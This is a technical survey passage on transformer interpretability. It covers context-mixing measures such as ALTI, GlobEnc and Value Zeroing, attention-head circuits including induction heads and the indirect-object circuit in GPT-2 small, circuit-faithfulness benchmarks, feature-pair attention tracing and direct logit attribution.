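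In translation, word pairings can be checked against reference datasets that record which source word corresponds to which translated word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English Transformer and paired each English word with the German word that had either the largest weight or the longest term. Pairing by length was more accurate. In one example, heads in earlier layers picked out "ein", which matches "a", the word the decoder had just taken in, while heads in later layers picked out "Schüler", which matches "student", the word it was about to produce. Reading such a head correctly therefore also depends on knowing whether to match the German word to the decoder's input word or its output word.

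### The target token's own share

So far the target token's existing vector has played no part, although the head's output is only an addition to it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the sum to include the residual stream and the normalisation that follows attention in BERT. If $z$ is the sum of all terms $z_j$, normalisation splits exactly as well:

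$$\text{LayerNorm}(z)=\sum_j\frac{z_j-\mu(z_j)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Each term loses its own mean, and all terms share the standard deviation of the whole. One can then compare what comes from other tokens with what the target keeps of itself. Kobayashi and colleagues called the result the context-mixing ratio:

$$r_i=\frac{\lVert\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow\text{context}}\rVert}{\lVert\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow\text{context}}\rVert+\lVert\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow i}\rVert}$$

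In the example, the head's output has a Euclidean length of 0.46. If the vector already at "is" had a length of 2, the ratio would be 0.46/2.46, or 19%, before normalisation.

Attention weights alone suggest that 97% of a token's new vector in BERT comes from other tokens, and the lengths of the attention terms suggest 85%. Including the residual stream lowers this share to 22%, and including normalisation lowers it to 18.8% (16.2% in RoBERTa). Rollout, which fixes the share at one half, therefore greatly overstates the mixing in these models. The share varied widely around its average in BERT, from 1.3% to 61.3%, and larger models mixed less per layer (37% in the smallest BERT and 15% in the large version).

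A low ratio could help explain why Hassid and colleagues could replace BERT's attention patterns with averages with a fairly small loss in performance. But it doesn't mean that BERT makes little use of context. Mohebbi and colleagues pointed out that after the first layer, the vector in the residual stream already contains information from other tokens, so counting it as the token's own information is misleading. Mixing also accumulates across layers. If each of twelve layers replaced 18.8% of a vector, only about 8% of the original would remain.

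### Why counting more of the layer made some scores worse

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) found in *GlobEnc* that a measure doesn't always improve as it takes in more of the layer. They combined term lengths across BERT's layers by rollout and compared the resulting importance scores with those from a gradient method, gradient times input. For sentences from film reviews, the rank correlations were as follows.

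| What the score includes | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | −0.11 |
| Lengths of attention terms | 0.44 |
| Lengths, with the residual stream | 0.73 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 |
| The same, with both normalisations | 0.77 |

Two other classification tasks showed the same collapse and recovery. A BERT layer normalises twice, once after attention and once after the feed-forward layer, and each time it multiplies every coordinate by a learned scale $\gamma$. A method that stops after the first normalisation measures vector lengths partway through the layer. If the first scales enlarge some coordinates and the second shrink them again, those coordinates dominate the lengths only at that point. Modarressi and colleagues concluded that including normalisation improves the analysis only when both steps are included.

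GlobEnc includes both normalisations but leaves out most of the feed-forward layer's effect. That layer is non-linear, so its output for a sum of terms isn't the sum of its outputs for each term. Value Zeroing avoids the problem by rerunning the whole Transformer layer. Later methods for decomposing the whole model are designed to carry each token's contribution through the non-linear step.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà also added the second normalisation to ALTI, and it made almost no difference. This suggests that the collapse in GlobEnc's scores came from using vector lengths, which a few large coordinates can distort, and not from normalisation alone. Current decoders normalise only a layer's input, so a head's terms enter the residual stream without the rescaling that caused the trouble in BERT, though normalisation still affects the value vectors.

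### Tests with a known cue word

Mohebbi and colleagues judged the measures on sentences where they knew which word should matter. The sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of minimally different sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", BERT has to choose "do" over "does", and only "pictures" determines the choice. They assembled 4,276 such examples of grammatical agreement and used half for testing. BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases, or 99% after further training on the task, so it must usually have used the cue word.

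Raw attention weights were worse than random scores at identifying the cue word, and term lengths were much better. Value Zeroing did best across the layers, measured by both the cue word's share of the total score and its rank. The results were similar for RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two other encoders, and changed little with a different distance measure.

Adding the residual stream and the first normalisation to the lengths made BERT appear unable to use the cue at all. This is partly because the scores for a target token add up to 1, and the target's own vector takes most of the total. In the three-token example, "France" has 52% of the combined length of the terms. Adding a vector of length 2 for "is" itself reduces that share to 14%, although the head does the same thing as before. The residual stream can't change the order of the other tokens, since it adds only to the target's own term,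 but normalisation can, because $\gamma$ scales the coordinates by different amounts. This score also leaves out the later parts of the layer.

This is consistent with the gain that Modarressi and colleagues got from including the residual stream. Combining layers requires knowing how much of each vector stays in place, but that same quantity mostly obscures which other token a single layer drew on.

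Mohebbi and colleagues then trained probes on each layer to use the vector at the blank to predict whether the agreement was singular or plural. The probes did better in layers where Value Zeroing scored the cue word higher, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation was 0.52 for term lengths and 0.10 for raw attention. Twelve layers are too few for the gap between 0.65 and 0.52 to mean much.

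Gradient methods had correlations between −0.77 and −1.00, and Mohebbi and colleagues concluded that they are unreliable for studying single layers. Another possible explanation is that a gradient on the answer and a context-mixing score measure different things, and both may be right. Once the information has moved from "pictures" to the blank, the answer no longer depends on the vector at "pictures", so the gradient there should fall.

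### Each method's own yardstick

The cue-word test measures plausibility, not faithfulness, so Mohebbi and colleagues also blanked out one word at a time and recorded how much BERT's confidence in the right answer fell. With layers combined by rollout, Value Zeroing correlated with these drops at 0.26 in the original BERT and 0.31 in the further-trained one. ALTI reached 0.17 and 0.19, and raw attention had a slightly negative correlation. All these correlations are weak, and the test may favour Value Zeroing because both work by removing information.

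GlobEnc scored −0.01 and −0.09 on the same comparison, although it had correlated at 0.77 with gradients on film reviews. These results come from different tasks and different standards of comparison. Mohebbi and colleagues objected to using gradient methods as a standard because their results vary too much from one method to another.

ALTI did best in its own evaluation. When Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà removed the highest-ranked words from film-review sentences, BERT's confidence in its classification fell by an average of 0.317 with ALTI's ranking, 0.223 with integrated gradients, 0.174 with GlobEnc and 0.074 with rollout. ALTI's drop shrank to 0.134 when they used lengths instead of closeness, but only to 0.300 when they measured closeness by Euclidean distance, so most of the gain came from taking direction into account.

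Across ten BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, ALTI's explanations varied less than those of gradient methods. This consistency is an advantage if the models compute their answers in the same way, but they could make the same predictions in different ways.

Each method performed best in its own developers' tests. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* acknowledges that no gold standard exists for what happens inside a model, so it relies on several independent tests. There is strong evidence that all of these measures improve on raw attention weights, but much weaker evidence about which is best.

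### From encoders to decoders

All the evidence so far comes from encoders, apart from the translation model. The sum of weighted transformed values doesn't require an encoder, but the methods were slow to reach generative models. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) still used GlobEnc scores from BERT-type encoders to shorten prompts for large language models. These scores reflect which words influenced the encoder, and the language model that receives the prompt may rely on other words.

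Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) applied Value Zeroing to a decoder, GPT-2 base, in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*. They took short Wikipedia biographies in which two to six words, such as "actor" or "he", indicated the person's gender, and had the model predict the last pronoun. They kept only the cases it predicted correctly. According to Value Zeroing, BERT relied mainly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. Raw attention and rollout showed no clear pattern.

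A change in the vector at the pronoun's position needn't affect the prediction, so Amirzadeh and colleagues ran a second test. They swapped the gender of every cue in the text, saved the resulting value vectors, and copied these one at a time into a run on the original text. The drops in the probability of the correct pronoun largely matched the first test's results. With only two cues, however, GPT-2's answer depended more on the first cue. The cues in those texts were a first name and a surname. A surname normally doesn't indicate gender, so it can alter a token's vector without helping the model choose between "he" and "she".

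The three-token example has the same weakness. Every measure ranks "France" first, but if later layers used only the first coordinate, the term for "France", (0, 0.4), would have no effect on the answer and "capital" would matter most. ALTI, GlobEnc and Value Zeroing all measure changes in a representation, not the effect on the answer, so ALTI gives the same explanation for every class a classifier could have chosen.

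Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM addresses this by combining the terms with gradients. For each token $i$ and layer, it multiplies the value vector $v_i$ by a token weight $\lambda_i$ and by the gradient $w$ of the next token's logit at the attention output. It then adds up the coordinates and discards negative totals:

$$H_i=\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{i,c}\Bigr)$$

A term that points in a direction irrelevant to the answer gets a score near zero, even if its norm is large. The weight $\lambda_i$ is computed from the match between query and key without softmax, because softmax would concentrate the weight on too few tokens.

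*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares Grad-ELLM with other methods, including Value Zeroing, on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Huang and Chan first corrected a bias in an existing test that keeps or blanks out each word at random, with a probability that depends on its score. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone, so they rescaled the scores to make every method keep the same expected share of words. Grad-ELLM then did well at finding words whose removal changed the output, but no method dominated at finding words that were enough to preserve it. Value Zeroing's success on BERT therefore hasn't made it generally better than other methods on current decoders.

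The amount of computation is another obstacle. Value Zeroing reruns each layer once for every source token, so a text of 10,000 tokens requires about as much computation as 10,000 ordinary passes through the model. Term lengths and ALTI need only one pass and some extra arithmetic.

Because ALTI and GlobEnc work one layer at a time, they use rollout to trace scores back to the input, as does Value Zeroing when it has to cover the whole model. On a decoder, rollout makes their scores drift towards early tokens. If a decoder mixed as little per layer as BERT does, the drift would be slower, but a token would still keep only about 0.1% of its own credit after 32 layers. Removing one value vector at a time can also hide redundancy. If two words both indicate that the subject is plural, the layer may produce nearly the same output without either one, and both will seem unimportant.

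A value vector of zero is also unnatural, since no real token is likely to produce one. Swapping in a vector from another text, as in the gender-swapped biographies, measures something different because it adds false information, which can have a far larger effect than losing the right information. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compared replacements for the values of distant tokens in long documents. Deleting this information raised the model's prediction loss by 0.266 nats (units of log-probability), whereas giving tokens the wrong identity raised it by 2.0. Zero is therefore better for measuring how much a token contributed, while a swapped value is better for testing whether a different token would change the model's answer.

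## Attention heads and the circuits they form

A measure such as ALTI or Value Zeroing can show that the vector at "is" depends more on "France" than on "capital", but not why a head attended to "France" or what that head does in other texts. To find out, researchers study the head's learned matrices, which are the same for every input, and the connections between heads.

### The query-key and output-value matrices

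GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers in this area often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each head's queries, keys and value vectors have 768/12 = 64. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's four matrices act in two pairs. One pair produces the attention score between target token $i$ and source token $j$:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(x_iW_Q)(x_jW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}=\frac{x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad W_{QK}=W_QW_K^\top$$

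The other pair produces the transformed value:

$$f(x_j)=x_j\,W_{OV},\qquad W_{OV}=W_VW_O$$

The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes when it attends there. As in the residual stream, the individual coordinates of queries and keys have no meaning, because rotating all the queries and keys together leaves the attention scores unchanged. The product matrices $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ don't have this ambiguity.

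Each product is a 768-by-768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because the calculation passes through a 64-entry vector. The output-value matrix therefore returns zero for at least 704 independent directions in the residual stream, and everything the head writes lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Two heads can share the stream without affecting each other if one writes to directions that the other doesn't read.

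In a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers, researchers can turn each head's $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ matrices into tables of tokens. $W_EW_{QK}W_E^\top$ gives a score for every pair of target and source tokens, and $W_EW_{OV}W_U$ gives how much attending to each token changes the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers search for the largest ones or summarise the whole table. By one such summary, 10 of the 12 heads in a model that Elhage and colleagues trained were mostly copying, meaning attention to a token made the same token or similar ones more likely to come next.

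The tables also explain some errors. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The output-value matrix receives only "keep", so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" whether the head is attending from "in" or "at".

### How an induction head completes a repeated sequence

Suppose a text contains "A B" and later reaches "A" again. A good guess for the next token is "B". A one-layer model can make this guess only if it learned in training that "B" often follows "A". Elhage and colleagues found that models with two attention layers learn a rule that works for any pair of tokens, and they called the heads that carry it out induction heads.

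An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. At the position of "B", this previous-token head attends to "A" and adds a transformed value to the residual stream. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two embeddings, the vector there becomes roughly $e_B+e_AW_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$, so it now contains the information that "A" came just before. When the model reaches the second "A", the induction head compares this token's query with the earlier keys. Leaving out normalisation and the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, its score for the position of "B" is:

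$$e_A\,W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\left(e_B+e_A\,W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\right)^{\!\top}=e_A\,W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\,e_B^\top+e_A\left[W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\left(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\right)^{\!\top}\right]e_A^\top$$

The last term compares "A" with itself. If the matrix in square brackets gives high scores to matching tokens, the induction head attends to the token after the earlier "A". Its output-value matrix then copies that token, which raises the logit for "B".

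Elhage and colleagues checked both parts of this account in the learned matrices. The bracketed matrix did favour matching tokens, and the output-value matrices did copy. They also gave the model a sequence of random tokens three times in a row, so that knowing which words usually go together would not help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. When the current token hadn't occurred before, these heads attended to the first token, as expected from an attention sink.

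A heat map of the induction head would correctly show attention from the second "A" to "B", but it would not show that this attention depends on a head in an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues call this dependence K-composition because the earlier head changes the later one's keys. Heads can also combine through queries or values.

### Searching for circuits in larger models

Multiplying matrices by hand works for a two-layer model, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 feed-forward layers and about 32,500 possible connections between components, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Researchers have several ways to find the few connections that make up the circuit for a particular task.

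Ablating one head at a time takes 144 runs for each text. Kadem and Zheng describe an early study that did this with BERT and found that most heads contributed little. Those heads may still matter, because redundancy can hide a head's importance, just as it can hide a word's.

Activation patching is more specific if the other run uses a text that differs in only one respect, because the patched head then loses only the information under study. Patching every connection separately takes tens of thousands of runs for a single pair of texts in GPT-2 small, and far more in a current model.

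Attribution patching estimates all these effects from gradients. If $m$ is the measured output, $h$ a component's activation and $\tilde h$ its activation on the other text, then:

$$m(\tilde h)-m(h)\approx(\tilde h-h)\cdot\nabla_h m$$

Gradients can estimate the effect of patching every component at once, using two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, but softmax often doesn't. Suppose a head puts 0.99 of its attention on one of two tokens, and the patch would lower that token's score by 9.2. The weight would fall to 0.01, but the gradient at 0.99 is only 0.99 × 0.01, so the linear estimate predicts a drop of about 0.09. Averaging the gradient over several steps between the two activations, as integrated gradients do, reduces this error but requires a few more runs.

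Information flow routes, which Ferrando and Voita proposed in 2024, need neither a second text nor an intervention. The method works backwards from the prediction, keeping a connection if one component's output closely resembles the vector that the next one received. It applies the idea behind ALTI's closeness measure to the whole network. They reported that it took about 100 times less computation than patching. However, resemblance doesn't establish causation, and the method traces what heads carry without explaining why they attended where they did.

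### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose this task because a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of their examples. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

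Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other connections alone. Patching the direct path from each head to the logits identified a few heads in the last layers. Three of these, which they called name mover heads, gave an average of 0.59 of their attention to "Mary".

To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vectors of many names from early in the model, multiplied them by each head's output-value matrix, and converted the results to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

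They then patched the inputs to the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) in earlier layers. These heads attend from the last word to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". The S-inhibition heads depend on duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the name as repeated. Induction heads also mark the name as repeated, with the help of previous-token heads. Nobody had predicted this use for induction heads, since their output here helps suppress a name instead of repeating it.

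The remaining two classes don't fit the simple rule. Negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps because hedging reduces the model's loss when its prediction is wrong. Backup name mover heads contribute little until someone ablates the regular name movers, and then they take over the copying. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it at each position. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, because setting outputs to zero had given noisy results. The average preserves the information that a name belongs at a given position, but not which name. With only the circuit intact, the model kept 87% of its original logit difference.

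The circuit failed the hardest of the other tests, which checked whether it contained everything the model uses for the task. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers. Ablating any one of these after the first did little harm, but ablating all eleven together left the model unable to do the task. So the circuit explains how names move between positions, but not what the feed-forward layers contribute.

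### What a faithfulness score depends on

The 87% figure depends on how the model was ablated as well as on the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in an ablation test: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, what to replace them with, at which token positions, whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. It compares seven well-known studies and finds that no two made the same six choices.

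One objection to the indirect-object circuit is that Wang and colleagues described specific connections between heads but tested only the heads. When an experimenter ablates the heads outside the circuit, the 26 inside can still exchange information along any route, including routes that aren't part of the proposed circuit. The test therefore supports the list of heads better than the connections between them. To test the connections, an experimenter has to replace the information passed along each connection outside the circuit.

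When Miller and colleagues varied such details on this and other published circuits, the scores changed considerably. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For example, if the replacement comes from sentences with three unrelated names, the circuit has to account for how the model distinguishes "Mary" from "John". If it comes from unrelated text, the circuit also has to account for how the model predicts that a name should come next. A circuit can therefore pass the first test and fail the second even if both experiments are done correctly.

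### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Scores from differently designed tests can't show which search method is best. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses the same tasks, altered texts and ablation for every method. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

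Each method ranks the connections in a model $N$. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked share $k$ as the circuit $C_k$ and patches everything else with activations from the altered text. Faithfulness compares the resulting logit difference $m$ with that of the full model and of a model in which everything has been patched:

$$f(C_k)=\frac{m(C_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Mueller and colleagues measure this at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculate the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness:

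$$\text{CMD}=\int_0^1\lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

Zero is the best possible value. They also trained a small model to use an indirect-object circuit they had specified in advance. For that model, they could score each method by how well it separates the circuit's connections from the rest. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen 2.5, indirect object | Llama 3.1, indirect object | Llama 3.1, hard science questions | Known circuit (higher is better) |
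|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Activation patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| The same, with integrated gradients on the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

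Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average. It even beat exact activation patching on Qwen, possibly because patching was so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. Patching also tests connections one at a time, which poorly predicts the effect of removing thousands at once. Methods that rank whole components did badly because adding a component to the circuit also adds all of its outgoing connections.

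Information flow routes scored worse than a random ranking in 3 of the 11 combinations of model and task, which suggests that they sacrifice a lot of accuracy to save computation. But the benchmark patches with altered texts, and Mueller and colleagues found that methods using the same altered texts to find a circuit had an advantage. On the model with the known circuit, where the scoring doesn't give those methods this advantage, information flow routes did as well as integrated gradients (0.71 each). That test covers only one small model, but it is the only one in the benchmark that compares results with a known circuit.

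A method can have a low CMD value without finding circuits small enough for a person to understand. Circuits with up to 1% of the connections make up only 1% of the range over which the benchmark calculates the area, and in GPT-2 small, 1% is already about 325 connections.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight more methods, submitted by three teams later that year, on the same benchmark. One team noticed that a connection's score could be positive for some sentences and negative for others in the same task. Dropping such connections gave circuits about as good as the best earlier ones in most cases, but much worse ones for Llama on multiple-choice questions (0.45, against 0.09 for plain attribution patching). Another team averaged the scores of several methods and did best on a second measure, which is higher when a circuit favours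 the right answer more strongly. On the indirect-object task, its GPT-2 circuits favoured the right name by more than twice as much as the full model did, averaged over circuit sizes. A circuit can outperform its model by leaving out components like the negative name movers. Such a circuit is useful for finding components that help the model answer correctly, but it doesn't fully describe what the model does.

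These methods automate the search and return a ranked list of connections. Researchers still need further experiments to work out what each head does, like those Wang and colleagues used to find that one head copies names and another suppresses them. Miller and colleagues note that circuits have taken researchers a great deal of effort. AI agents might take over some of this work, but published circuits are a poor test of whether they can, because an agent may remember the circuit rather than discover it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 described the indirect-object circuit, listing several classes of head and citing the literature.

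### Tracing attention scores to pairs of features

Patching can show that a head's attention to "Mary" matters, but explaining why the head attends there takes further experiments on its queries and keys. Anthropic researchers had the same problem with attribution graphs, which map how learned features inside a model influence one another. They held all attention weights fixed to keep the calculations linear. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph in effect showed only that the model produced "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally".

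Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used the query-key matrix to fill this gap. They first trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, plus a constant and an error. They call these directions features, and label each one according to the texts in which it is active. If feature $p$ has direction $v_p$ and strength $\alpha_p(i)$ at token $i$, the attention score splits into a sum over pairs:

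$$s_{ij}\sqrt{d_k}=\sum_{p,q}\alpha_p(i)\,\alpha_q(j)\;v_p\,W_{QK}\,v_q^\top+\text{terms with the constants and errors}$$

Each term in the sum pairs one feature at the target token with one at the source token. A researcher can sort the terms by size and look at the largest.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, this produced a more detailed version of the induction mechanism. Some heads connected "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it, mainly by matching features for first names with features for titles that precede names. At the second "Aunt", the important heads combined a general tendency to attend to names with a more specific tendency to attend to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the feature for names of aunts and uncles only in the keys of these heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly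 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the other heads' attention. This suggests that other heads compensate, much like the backup name movers.

In another case, Haiku has to say whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour word to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they clash. Each group writes a different signal, one leading to "Yes" and the other to "No". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer to "No". The same heads seemed to check whether 18+5=23. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

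The explanation can be incomplete even though the sum is exact. The method explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that kept attention away from those tokens. Rotary positions, which many current models use, make the query-key calculation depend on the two tokens' positions as well as their features. Errors in the autoencoders can also hide parts of a mechanism. In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues traced the attention to a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't fully trace how the model had determined which answer was correct.

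The features themselves are also questionable. In a separate part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues tested which directions best match a known variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the plain coordinates of the model's vectors, while directions trained to match the variable did best. A feature's label may therefore suggest a cleaner concept than the model uses, and the interventions in these case studies are more convincing than the labels.

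Other researchers split the query-key space without a large set of learned features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals from one component that cause a later head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small subspaces in which queries and keys match on one property, such as the category of a word. It also calculates how much of the attention score these subspaces leave unexplained.

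### Heads that do more than one thing

All of these case studies begin with a chosen task. Wang and colleagues named their heads for what they do in sentences from 15 templates, which may be a small part of what the heads do in ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026), a follow-up to the work on feature pairs, examined heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku across a broad range of texts.

Earlier work had found that one of these heads helps measure the width of a line of text. The head also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens into which Haiku splits a year, such as "1" and "776". Its queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each function. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit they hadn't noticed in the attention patterns or the feature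 pairs.

An attention head can keep several functions separate by itself partly because it can write in many independent directions. The number of directions equals the rank of its output-value matrix, which is at most 64 in GPT-2 small. A feed-forward neuron can write in only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need the output of other neurons to tell them apart.

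A head that appears to do one thing may also be mislabeled. Kamath and colleagues found a head that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also picked out the sentiment of a text and the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think it generally finds content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. They aren't certain, partly because they have no description precise enough to test against every example.

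Controlled sentences can reveal a mechanism that is hard to see in ordinary text. One head seemed to attend to places and people without any clear pattern. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country when one of them doesn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's learned matrices are consistent with this result. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities tend to point in similar directions (average cosine similarity 0.17), but the head's query for the country and its keys for those cities point in opposing directions (−0.47).

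In ordinary text, many of the head's examples still didn't fit. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head directed 0.87 of the attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a seemingly unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position, so "a" represented a country that didn't match Ivory Coast. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08. The words alone weren't enough to work this out, and explaining this one attention weight took several kinds of analysis.

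Luger and colleagues would prefer to split whole attention layers into simpler units, each with one function, as researchers do with some success for feed-forward layers. Existing attempts give each unit a single output direction. This can separate the functions of the line-width head, but it splits functions such as copying into many pieces, because they need a different output for every token. Units with more directions would avoid this, but researchers have little experience interpreting them.

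## Splitting an output score among the components

Path patching needs a separate intervention for each head whose effect on the logits a researcher wants to measure. Direct logit attribution estimates the same effects from a single ordinary run. Because the final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, multiplying each output by the unembedding gives the amount that component adds to the answer's logit. Ferrando and colleagues list this method among the common techniques for finding circuits.

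### One term for each component

Let $c$ stand for any one of the vectors that add up to the final vector at the last position $n$ (the token's embedding and the output of each head and feed-forward layer), $\sigma$ for the root mean square of their sum, and $W_U[:,w]$ for the column of the unembedding that belongs to token $w$. In a model with RMSNorm, the logit for $w$ is:

$$f_w(x)=\frac{\left(\sum_c c\right)\odot\gamma}{\sigma}\,W_U[:,w]=\sum_c\frac{c\odot\gamma}{\sigma}\,W_U[:,w]$$

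Each term on the right is one component's contribution to the score. With LayerNorm, we also subtract each vector's mean, as in the formula Kobayashi and colleagues used for BERT, and the learned shift $\beta$ adds a constant.

The same arithmetic works for smaller parts. A feed-forward layer's credit splits into one term for each neuron, and a head's credit splits into one term for each source token $j$:

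$$\frac{\left(a_{nj}\,x_jW_{OV}\right)\odot\gamma}{\sigma}\,W_U[:,w]$$

In "The capital of France is", this term would be how much a head added to the logit for "Paris" by attending to "France". Unlike a score from ALTI or Value Zeroing, it measures the effect on a particular answer.

However, a logit has meaning only relative to other logits. If a component adds 5 to every logit, it gets a credit of 5 for "Paris" without changing any probability. Researchers therefore often divide the difference between two logits among the components, replacing $W_U[:,w]$ with $W_U[:,w]-W_U[:,o]$ for another token $o$. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes that this difference equals the difference between the two log-probabilities. The result depends on the choice of $o$. A head that raises the logits of all capital cities equally gets no credit for "Paris"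 over "Rome", but it may get a lot for "Paris" over "the".

### The frozen normalisation scale

The formula keeps $\sigma$ at its value from the original run, a trick that *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes as "widely applied". The terms still add up to the correct score, but a component's credit is no longer the amount the score would drop if that component were removed.

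Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), and one head wrote (2, 0) of it. The score direction is (1, 0), and $\gamma$ is 1 throughout. The root mean square of (3, 4) is 3.54, so the score is 3/3.54 = 0.849, and the head's credit is 2/3.54 = 0.566. Without the head, the vector would be (1, 4), with a root mean square of 2.92 and a score of 0.343. Removing the head therefore lowers the score by 0.506, which is less than the head's credit.

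Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for this change. If $\sigma'$ is the new scale and $A$ the credit of a component that someone removes completely, then:

$$\Delta f=\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)f-\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}A$$

In the example, $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.213, so the change is 0.180 − 0.686 = −0.506. The smaller divisor enlarges the rest of the score, which offsets part of the loss.

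Other components of the same final vector could have credits that are much more misleading:

| What the component wrote | Credit | Change in score without it |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.566 | −0.506 |
| (1.5, 2) | 0.424 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | +0.328 |

The vector (1.5, 2) points in the same direction as (3, 4), so removing it only halves the length of the final vector, and normalisation cancels the change. The vector (0, 2) adds nothing in the score direction, but it increases $\sigma$, which lowers the score.

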